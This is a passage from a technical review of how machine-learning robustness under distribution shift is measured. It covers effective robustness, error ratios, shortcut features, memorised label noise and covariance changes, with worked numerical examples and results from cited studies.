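If local rainfall has the same average and spread in the test years as in the training years, the constant emulator's error doesn't change. With a spread of 2 mm a day, its RMSE is 2.0 mm a day in both periods, so its relative degradation is zero. A skilful emulator whose RMSE rises from 0.5 to 0.7 mm a day has a relative degradation of 40%. If rainfall varies less in the test years, the constant emulator even appears to improve. Its weakness would show up for temperature, because the average changes. With a spread of 2 °C and a warming of 3 °C, its RMSE would rise from 2.0 to 3.6 °C.

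Noise in the reference data can also hide degradation. Suppose an emulator's error in the response to emissions doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 °C, and researchers score it against a single ESM run with internal variability of 0.8 °C. The squares of the error and the variability add, so the measured RMSE rises by only 2.3%, from 0.806 to 0.825 °C.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate skill from stability in self-driving car models that predict a vehicle's path from its past movement, the map and the other road users. It uses about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and withholds three kinds in turn: those crowded with irrelevant road users, those with subtle safety risks, and those on unusual road layouts. It compares four transformer models with a naive model that receives only the vehicle's past path.

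Their score compares a model with a reference on five error measures $m$ and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_m \sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{ID}}^{\text{ref}}}{m_{\text{ID}}}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{ref}}}{m_{\text{OOD}}}}$$

For "quality", the reference is the naive model. For "stability", it is the same architecture trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. Higher is better for both. Averaging over the three shifts gives:

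| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues describe the quality and stability rankings as nearly inverse, and the rank correlation is −0.8. The naive model ranks last for quality and first for stability. As with the constant emulator, they explain that a weak predictor may degrade little because its predictions were already poor.

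This is only weak evidence for a general trade-off, because it comes from five models and depends on the road-layout test. Averaged over the other two tests, the naive model falls to fourth for stability and the rank correlation becomes +0.6. On the road-layout test, the naive model's error in final position was about 8 metres on both familiar and withheld scenes, compared with about 10.6 metres under the random split. Easier scenes can't fully explain this, because both splits divide the same collection. The researchers trained each model only once per split, so luck in training may have contributed.

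The collision figures from the safety test show more clearly how a low starting rate can make relative degradation look worse. The share of scenes in which the predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user rose from 2.2% to 3.2% for AutoBot and from 5.2% to 6.6% for Wayformer. AutoBot had the lower rate on both tests and the smaller increase in percentage points, but its relative degradation was 45%, against 27% for Wayformer.

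### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't reward or penalise a model for its ID accuracy. They fit a baseline $\beta$ to ordinary models, which gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each ID accuracy, and define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

Effective robustness shows whether a model does better OOD than ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. Every model on the probit line with slope 0.7 has an effective robustness of zero, which is sensible because these models differ only in skill. In the opening example, the model that fell from 80% to 75% has the higher effective robustness if the baseline's OOD accuracy rises by more than one point between ID accuracies of 80% and 90%.

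Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which gained only about one or two points. One model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

A positive value doesn't make a model worth using. Take the 95% model from the table and have it answer at random half the time. Its ID accuracy becomes 72.5% and its OOD accuracy 68.8%. The line predicts 66.2%, so the spoiled model has an effective robustness of +2.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure for a modified model $f'$ made from an original $f$:

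$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

They call this measure relative robustness, though it is unrelated to relative degradation. The spoiled model's relative robustness is −18.8 points. They also found a real case of this conflict in models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. On a test that scores each model on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the average relative robustness of those with the ResNet-50 architecture was −8.5 points.

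Effective robustness also depends on the baseline, which is not always a single line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while among stronger models, accuracy on it rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the baseline in two pieces.

When models have different training data, the choice of ID test can change which ones appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test was held-out YFCC photographs. Each group appeared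 more robust when the ID test came from the other group's data source, because a low ID score lowers the OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts.

Shi and colleagues replace the line with a plane that uses both ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

The logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretches the accuracy scale much as the probit does. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the ImageNet models' effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.9 points with one in-distribution test to 0.6 with two, so most of their apparent advantage came from the choice of test. The same problem would affect a comparison between an emulator pre-trained on many climate simulations and one trained on a single climate model's history.

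The baseline also needs models with a range of ID accuracies. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, studied 15 pre-trained networks that turn a picture of a white blood cell into a list of numbers. They left the networks unchanged, trained a simple classifier on each one's output to recognise five cell types, and tested the classifiers on images from other laboratories and scanners. They scored each classifier by macro-F1, the average across cell types of a measure that penalises both missed cells and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

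On data from the original source, all 15 models scored between 0.980 and 0.997. On MLL23, the dataset with the largest shift, they scored between 0.386 and 0.704. The ID scores have hardly any horizontal spread through which to fit a line. If every model had the same ID score, $\beta$ would be a constant and $\rho$ would be the OOD score minus that constant. Sharma and Tapadiva accordingly found that effective robustness mostly repeated the OOD ranking and was uninformative.

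Relative degradation is an even worse measure of robustness here. If error is defined as one minus macro-F1, the error of RedDino, the best network on MLL23, rises from 0.006 to 0.296, nearly fiftyfold. The error of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for comparison rises from 0.092 to 0.745, about eightfold. By this measure the ResNet-18 is the most stable model, although it has the lowest macro-F1 on both datasets.

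The ID scores were also a poor guide to choosing a network for MLL23. DinoBloom-L ranked first on the original source but tenth on MLL23, where choosing it over RedDino would have lowered macro-F1 by 0.15. Image size may explain part of that gap, since DinoBloom-L moved up to the middle of the ranking at its usual, higher resolution. On another dataset, Matek, DinoBloom-L was again the best.

### Harder data or worse transfer

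A model can also do worse after a shift because the new data are harder. Taori and colleagues limited this problem by using test sets whose labels people had checked, and they cite evidence that people are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Nobody can judge by eye how hard a month of weather is to predict, so climate researchers need another way to control for difficulty.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, describe one for language tasks. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 there, and 75 on both B and C. By the usual measure it loses 15 points each time. But if the same kind of model scores 80 on B after training on B, only 5 of those points are due to training on the wrong domain. If it scores only 70 on C after training on C, the model from A is 5 points better than the local one. In general,

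$$\underbrace{S_{AA} - S_{AB}}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{S_{BB} - S_{AB}}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{S_{AA} - S_{BB}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

where $S_{AB}$ is the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. In experiments with over 14,000 domain shifts, Calderon and colleagues found that harder test data often explained a large source drop. Averaged over every pair of domains in both directions, the source and target drops are equal, because the differences in difficulty cancel. They don't cancel for a single shift in one direction, such as from the past to 2080.

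Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use a ratio for the same purpose. For an emulator $f_i$ trained on group $i$ and tested on group $j$, the error ratio is

$$e_r(i,j) = \frac{L(f_i \text{ on } j)}{L(f_j \text{ on } j)}$$

The error ratio compares a model's error on the test group with the error of the same kind of model trained on that group. Suppose an emulator trained on winter has an error of 0.50 in winter and 0.75 in summer, and the same architecture trained on summer has an error of 0.60 in summer. The first emulator's summer error is 1.5 times its winter error, so its relative degradation is 50%, but its error ratio is only 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. The remaining factor, 0.60/0.50 or 1.2, is the difference in difficulty between the two seasons, and 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5.

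Calculating the ratio requires training data from the test group. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes the satellite and tumour datasets, calls measuring a drop due to shift "a crucial but subtle question". It often couldn't construct the preferred ID comparison and had to decide case by case. For 2080, only an ESM can supply that training data.

The ratio can also fall below 1 if another group provides better training data than the test group itself. Because its denominator is the error of the same kind of model, the ratio doesn't measure how accurate that kind of model is. When Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared four models of radiation at the Earth's surface, a physical formula with only 38 adjustable parameters was the most robust by this measure but the least accurate on ID data.

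## How a better fit can cause worse transfer

In the invented example, emulator A had a smaller error than emulator B on both the past and 2080. The order could have reversed, and not only by chance, because whatever made A more accurate on the past could also make it less accurate in 2080. Miller and colleagues' theorem rules this out by assuming that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier and that the noise changes only in size. Shortcut features and memorised noise can violate the first assumption, and a change in the shape of the covariance violates the second.

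### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the target in training, but its relationship to the target can weaken or reverse in other data. In a simple example, two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common, and each of two features equals $y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights 1 and $b$. Within each class, this sum has mean $(1+b)y$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+b^2}$.

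After the shift, the first feature is as good as before, but the second has mean $ry$ instead of $y$. The accuracies are

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right), \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+rb}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right)$$

| Weight on the shortcut, $b$ | ID | OOD, shortcut at half strength ($r = 0.5$) | OOD, shortcut reversed ($r = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
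| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

When the shortcut reverses, the classifiers' ranking reverses too, and the best ID classifier performs at chance. When the shortcut loses only half its strength, both classifiers that use it still beat the one that ignores it, although the one that uses it most is no longer the best. In general, OOD accuracy rises with $b$ until $b = r$ and then falls. A classifier that relies fully on the shortcut beats one that ignores it as long as $r$ is above $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. So the relation between ID and OOD accuracy across the same three classifiers can be positive or negative, depending on the size of the shift.

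A shortcut can also fail by getting noisier. If the second feature keeps its mean but its noise variance grows from 1 to more than 3, the classifier with $b = 1$ again does worse than the one with $b = 0$. This agrees with the condition Salaudeen et al. give in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, where the positive correlation goes away when the misleading association reverses or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

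A better fit can also cause worse transfer in regression, the kind of task emulators perform when they predict numbers. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding one shortcut feature to a linear regression can lower its ID error and raise its OOD error. In the proof, the shortcut is a noisy copy of the target, and the shift changes only the amount of noise. For example, let the target be $y = x + e$, where $x$ is a reliable input and $e$ is an unpredictable part with variance 1. A second input is $z = y + u$, where $u$ has variance 1 in training. Predicting $y$ from $x$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 both ID and OOD. The best ID prediction from both inputs is their average, $(x+z)/2$, which halves the ID error to 0.5. If the variance of $u$ then rises to 4, the error of the average becomes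 $(1+4)/4 = 1.25$, which is higher than the error from using $x$ alone.

More training data from the same distribution wouldn't help. The best ID weights include the shortcut, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of those weights more precise. Teney and colleagues likewise note that, in general, drawing more samples from a biased distribution doesn't remove the bias. They also suggest, informally, that larger shifts turn more features into shortcuts. ID accuracy would then be a good guide under mild shifts and a poor or misleading one under larger shifts, while no model would do well under extreme shifts.

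A damaging shortcut makes ID accuracy misleading only when models differ in how much they rely on it. Suppose that every classifier uses $b = 0.5$, and they differ only in the standard deviation $s$ of the noise in their reading of the first feature. The probits of their accuracies are $1.5/\sqrt{s^2+0.25}$ before the shift and $0.5/\sqrt{s^2+0.25}$ after the shortcut reverses. The second is always a third of the first, so the classifiers lie exactly on a line. A classifier with $s = 1$ falls from 91.0% to 67.3%, and one with $s = 0.5$ falls from 98.3% to 76.0%. All of them lose accuracy, but the best ID classifier is still the best OOD.

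The most direct way to find a shortcut is to retest the model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the target. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) tested colour this way, using buses and trucks, which are mostly white in common driving datasets. Increasing the colour bias from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy on trucks by 4.2% but lowered their detection score on an unbiased test set by 21%.

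Another check is to withhold an input that the task requires. A model that still does well must be using something else to reach the answer. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score an AI system's answers, in this case to questions about images. When the researchers removed the images, the models were still highly accurate on ID tests using text alone, but they generalised poorly OOD.

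Both checks require a suspected shortcut. Without one, it helps to look at accuracy on groups of test cases as well as the average. If the shortcut in the two-feature example reverses for 5% of the OOD cases and stays intact for the rest, average OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy (84.1%, 89.8% and 90.0%), but accuracy on the reversed cases falls from 84% to 50%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that such averages can make harmful shortcuts look rare.

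### Memorised noise

A large network can fit all its training labels, including any that are wrong. Many networks that memorise these errors are still accurate on ID data, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the errors can make them less accurate after a shift.

In this setting, a few "signal" features determine the true label, many "nuisance" features are unrelated to it, and a fraction of the training labels are flipped. Because the signal features predict only the true label, a classifier that fits every training example must also put weight on nuisance features, using their accidental values to identify the mislabelled examples. The distribution shift changes only the nuisance features.

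A made-up example shows why the ID test can miss this. Suppose the signal contributes $+1$ or $-1$ to a classifier's score, and 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.05 and random values with a standard deviation of 0.3. On ID data the random values mostly cancel. Their total contribution has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.15$, which is almost never enough to overturn the signal. Now suppose a shift lowers every nuisance feature by 0.25, which lowers every score by $0.05 \times 0.25 \times 100 = 1.25$. Inputs from the positive class now have an average score of $-0.25$, and the classifier gets about 95% of them wrong. It still gets the negative class right, so its overall accuracy is about 52% if the classes are equally common. The effect of the shift grows in proportion to the number of nuisance features, while the random variation grows only with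 the square root of that number. With ten nuisance features instead of 100, the shift would lower scores by only 0.125 and would do no harm.

Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$ that uses $m$ nuisance features. It has three conditions:

1. The weights on those features all have sizes between $\tau$ and $M$, so none is negligible.
2. The average shift, $\nu$, points against the weights. Formally, $-\sum_i \hat w_i\nu_i \ge \gamma\sum_i|\hat w_i|$ for some $\gamma > 0$, where the sums run over the $m$ features.
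3. No positive score is larger than $\tau\gamma m$, so no input is too safe for the shift to overturn.

Suppose also that the shifts in different features are independent, with random spread of at most about $\sigma$ (in technical terms, sub-Gaussian). Then the shift turns any positive score negative, or at least to zero, with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\left(\tau\gamma - C/m\right)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

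where $C$ is the largest positive score. In the example, $m = 100$, $\tau = M = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. Ignoring the small random part of the scores, $C = 1$. If $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Gamma = 12.5$ and the classifier is almost certain to reverse its answer. With ten nuisance features the third condition fails and the theorem says nothing. A corollary relaxes that condition, so that the bound on the damage depends on the share of inputs with small scores.

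The second condition deserves the most scrutiny, because a shift in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weights in high dimensions. Miller and colleagues' theorem works for the same reason. Sanyal and colleagues consider the condition mild because a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular, but the shift has to line up with the memorised weights to have a large effect. If each of the 100 features moved by 0.25 in a random direction, the typical push would be $0.05 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.125$, a tenth as large as the push from the coordinated shift.

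Sanyal and colleagues simulated linear classification with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. They trained classifiers on datasets of different sizes, with either clean labels or 20% of the labels flipped. For each trained classifier, they built a shift that moved the nuisance features by 0.25 against the signs of its weights. More data improved both ID and OOD accuracy when the labels were clean. With flipped labels, it still raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise and so put more weight on nuisance features. This negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy appeared when the angle between the shift and the most damaging direction was below 45 degrees, and it gradually turned positive as the angle approached 90.

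Their experiments on images are more persuasive because the shift didn't depend on the trained model. In one, networks had to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below five. The colour was linked to the label, but much more weakly in the test data than in the training data. Among networks that fitted all their training labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few of those labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

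The other experiment used satellite images from the FMoW collection. The researchers chose training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of region and label, applied label noise with probability 0.5, and fine-tuned about 400 networks. They tested these on the original OOD set of later images, with the following results:

| Label noise | Region linked to label | Network fits every training label | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
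|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Yes | No | Yes | Almost none |

The last row suggests what causes the alignment. Noise without a shortcut eliminated the correlation but didn't reverse it, and a shortcut without noise left it positive. Models with higher ID accuracy did worse OOD only when both were present. A noise level of 0.5 is very high for a real dataset, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common.

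*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) offers an explanation for how shortcuts and memorisation together worsen transfer. In its simplified setup, a network first learns a shortcut that is right for most training examples. If it can't memorise the exceptions, it can only reduce its remaining error by learning the real feature, and it then generalises well. If each example also has unique features, the network can use them to memorise the exceptions. Its training error then goes to zero, so further training doesn't correct its reliance on the shortcut.

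A network can memorise wrong labels and still learn the correct rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, as on a clock). Even with 80% label noise, the networks formed an internal structure for the correct rule, which the researchers could extract to get near-perfect test accuracy. Fitting the wrong labels had suppressed this structure in the output, so poor answers from a network that has memorised noise don't prove that it failed to learn the rule.

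Training error can reveal memorisation. If checks on a sample indicate that 10% of the training labels are wrong, a model that matches 99% of all the training labels must have fitted many mistakes. Developers can also save copies of a model during training and compare their accuracy on ID data and on data from a different source. If ID accuracy keeps improving while accuracy on the other source falls, the later training is harming transfer. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes a signal that doesn't depend on accuracy. As a network memorises corrupted labels, the gradients that individual examples produce in its last layer spread over more independent directions, and this spread collapses once the network has fitted those labels.

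The problem shouldn't arise when the labels are clean or when the model is far from fitting every label. It also requires a shift that moves the nuisance features in a harmful direction. Climate emulators rarely have mislabelled data, but internal variability in a single ESM run can act much like label noise.

### A change in the shape of the noise

Miller and colleagues' theorem assumes that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction. Real data aren't like that. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so broad patches of light and dark vary a lot from image to image, while fine pixel-by-pixel patterns vary little. The covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, records how much the data vary in each direction. With class means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ satisfies

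$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}$$

If the shift changes the covariance to $\Sigma'$ and leaves the means alone, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \sqrt{\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

All classifiers lie on one line through the origin if the square root has the same value for each of them. This happens when $\Sigma'$ is a multiple of $\Sigma$, because $\theta$ cancels. But if the shift adds isotropic noise with variance $s^2$, then $\Sigma' = \Sigma + s^2I$ and

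$$\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta} = 1 + \frac{s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$$

This ratio depends on $\theta$ unless $\Sigma$ is isotropic. It is largest for classifiers that put large weights on directions in which the training data hardly vary.

Suppose one feature has means $\pm1$ and variance 1, and another has means $\pm0.2$ and variance 0.01. The second has a weak signal but even weaker noise, so the best ID classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. The table compares two kinds of added noise with almost the same total variance. Isotropic noise adds 0.5 to each feature's variance, and matched noise doubles it.

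| Weights | ID | OOD, isotropic noise | OOD, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| (1, 5) | 96.3% | 70.2% | 89.7% |
| (1, 20) | 98.7% | 63.6% | 94.3% |

Matched noise keeps the ranking, but isotropic noise reverses it because the large weight that made good use of the second feature's faint, clean signal also amplifies the new noise. This resembles the failure of a shortcut, since the second feature's signal-to-noise ratio has fallen sharply. However, it can occur without any misleading association in the training data, and the added noise is equally large in both features.

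Miller and colleagues tested the idea on real images. They evaluated one collection of models trained on CIFAR-10 on two noisy versions of the test set, one with isotropic Gaussian noise and one with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. The noise was of similar magnitude in both. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

That is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, but noise shape can't be the whole explanation. An $R^2$ of 0.93 is still below the 0.99 they found for many other shifts. They also found that the same corruptions gave more linear trends for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models, and did not establish why. The algebra also applies to linear classifiers on raw inputs, while deep networks transform their inputs many times before the final linear step.

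The algebra also suggests keeping $\lVert\theta\rVert$ small as a remedy. In a simulation with 500 features, Miller and colleagues found that the linear models with strong OOD accuracy were those with a heavier penalty on the squared weights. Penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights didn't produce good OOD accuracy.

For regression, a change in covariance can make previously harmless memorisation harmful. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study linear models that fit every noisy training label exactly, using the smallest possible weights. Let there be $n$ training examples, $k$ directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and effectively $R$ directions in which they vary a little. If the shift multiplies the variance by $\alpha$ in the first group and by $\beta$ in the second, the extra error caused by label noise is, up to constant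 factors,

$$V_{\text{ID}} \approx \frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}, \qquad V_{\text{OOD}} \approx \alpha\,\frac{k}{n} + \beta\,\frac{n}{R}$$

in units of the label noise's own variance. With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $R = 100{,}000$, the ID value is 0.02. If the low-variance directions become ten times as variable ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$), it rises to 0.11. With $R$ at ten million, the same shift raises it only from 0.0101 to 0.011, because the model has spread the memorised noise over so many directions that little of it sits in any one of them.

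Mallinar and colleagues saw the expected pattern when they fitted such models to two-class CIFAR-10 data. Noise added variance in the low-variance directions and reduced accuracy. Blurring removed variance and raised accuracy above its level on the original test. Small neural networks followed the theory only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. Some emulators could meet that condition. A run from 1850 to 2014 contains 1,980 monthly maps, and each map on a 96 by 144 grid has 13,824 values. However, neighbouring cells are so similar that the effective number of dimensions is much smaller.

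Developers can look for this problem by comparing the covariance of the new inputs with that of the training inputs, which doesn't require labels. They can also add a little isotropic noise to the held-out ID data and see which models lose the most accuracy. For deep networks, it makes more sense to compare covariances in the last layer before the output. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for CIFAR-10 models under isotropic noise, using labels to treat each class separately. The cosine similarity between the original and noisy data averaged 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances, where 1 means that only the scale has changed. Models with ID accuracies of 92% to 95% had OOD accuracies from 10% to 50%.

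This problem disappears when the covariance keeps its shape. Kim and colleagues nearly achieved this by recalculating the networks' internal normalisation statistics on the unlabelled noisy images, which raised the similarities to 0.99 and 0.97. The Gaussian model then predicted a line with a slope of 0.751, and they measured 0.758.

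## Reversals in real data and why benchmarks miss them

Most of the reversals so far came from algebra, simulations or datasets that researchers had deliberately altered. ID accuracy is also a poor guide to OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, an ordinary medical dataset. The task is to decide whether a small image patch from a slide of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The OOD patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently.

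Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of model from scratch on Camelyon17, with different random seeds. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

### Equally accurate models that differ

The usual explanation is underspecification, meaning the training data allow several solutions that are equally accurate ID but rely on different features. In the two-feature example from the previous section, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature and one that uses only the shortcut both have an ID accuracy of 84.1%. If the shortcut carries no information at a new hospital, the first still scores 84.1%, while the second scores 50%. ID accuracy can't be used to choose between them, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed may determine which one training produces.

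Random seeds don't fully explain the wide spread on Camelyon17, which remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't tighten the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread a lot but didn't eliminate it.

Some of the spread may come from the test set. Patches from one slide look alike, so thousands of patches may contain far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy became much more variable when they did this to the test set than to the training set. Still, even with 100 independent cases, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of only 4 points, which is small compared with a 45-point range.

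### A more varied pool of models

Underspecification explains why ID accuracy can fail to predict OOD accuracy, but not why models with higher ID accuracy would have lower OOD accuracy. In a large earlier study, Wenzel and colleagues found that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy on some datasets and varied with no clear relation to it on others, but they found no dataset where it fell. Teney and colleagues suspected that the models in such studies were too similar to reveal an inverse relationship.

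They started from ten networks that the creators of the Camelyon17 benchmark had trained with different seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then trained further classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

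$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's description of image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$th classifier. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ measures how much each feature affects that classifier's output, so the dot product is large when two classifiers depend on the same features. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty produced classifiers with a wide range of ID accuracies.

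Among the ordinary models from a single starting network, OOD accuracy tended to fall slightly as ID accuracy rose with further training. ID accuracy varied so little that some of these patterns were visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern was much clearer among the diverse models. For several starting networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the models with the highest ID accuracy were not the most accurate on data from the new hospital.

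Two common practices would have hidden this decline. The first is pooling models that aren't comparable. Suppose that, as ID accuracy rises from 97% to 98%, OOD accuracy falls from 90% to 86% for one starting network and from 75% to 71% for another. On a joint plot, the 15-point gap between the networks hides the 4-point decline within each. The second is keeping only fully trained models, which in this example leaves two points with the same ID accuracy. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models from all ten networks after ten passes of training, the points formed a vertical line with no sign of a decline.

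Choosing models by ID accuracy has the same effect. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, obtained 98% to 99% each time, and then reported no correlation with OOD accuracy. With so little variation in ID accuracy, a correlation would have been hard to detect. The practice is also hard to correct, because anyone who assumes that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy will discard the models that could be counterexamples.

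Teney and colleagues tested five other datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. They used standard training methods and recorded both accuracies after every pass through the data.

| Dataset | Task | OOD test | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime preprints | Sort abstracts into 172 subjects | Different years | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Recognise two types of bird | Link between bird and background reversed | Clear trade-off |
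| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | Worst-scoring group of comments | Trade-off after fine-tuning, minimal if only the last layer is trained |
| WildTime yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Different years | Mostly positive, slight trade-off among the best models |
| WildTime hospital records | Predict readmission | Different years | Mostly positive |

The Waterbirds result is unsurprising because the dataset's designers built the reversal in. The three WildTime datasets are closer to the flood-planning agency's problem because their shift comes from the passage of time, and only one of them showed a clear trade-off. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are, and their sample is too small to tell.

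The best published methods on Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat all of Teney and colleagues' models on both ID and OOD accuracy, so the trade-off there is not a fixed limit. Knowing that a model with lower ID accuracy might do better OOD is also not enough to identify that model. Teney and colleagues could identify theirs only because they had labels from the new hospital.

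### Tests that leave the shortcut intact

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to improve performance on new distributions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for these methods with seven datasets. It found that carefully implemented ordinary training, which only minimises average error on the training data, matched or beat the specialised methods. This is odd if shortcuts are a serious problem, because ordinary training does nothing to avoid them.

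Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified if its OOD data don't include a change that makes shortcuts harmful. (Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" to mean a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.) Under the condition Salaudeen et al. had already given, a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut reverses or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

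The two-feature example shows how much weakening is enough. A classifier that gives the shortcut weight $b$ does worse OOD than one that ignores it when the shortcut's remaining strength, $r$, satisfies

$$r < \frac{\sqrt{1+b^2}-1}{b}$$

The threshold falls from 0.41 for $b = 1$ to 0.24 for $b = 0.5$ and 0.05 for $b = 0.1$. A test can therefore lower the score of a classifier that relies heavily on a shortcut and still raise the score of one that relies on it lightly. Every classifier that uses the shortcut will score lower only if the shortcut becomes useless or reverses.

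Changing the source of the data isn't enough to meet the condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. A second hospital would have different scanners and patients, but it would also treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes. A model that had learned to find tubes could therefore do well on X-rays from both hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. To expose this failure, a test would need to include X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes.

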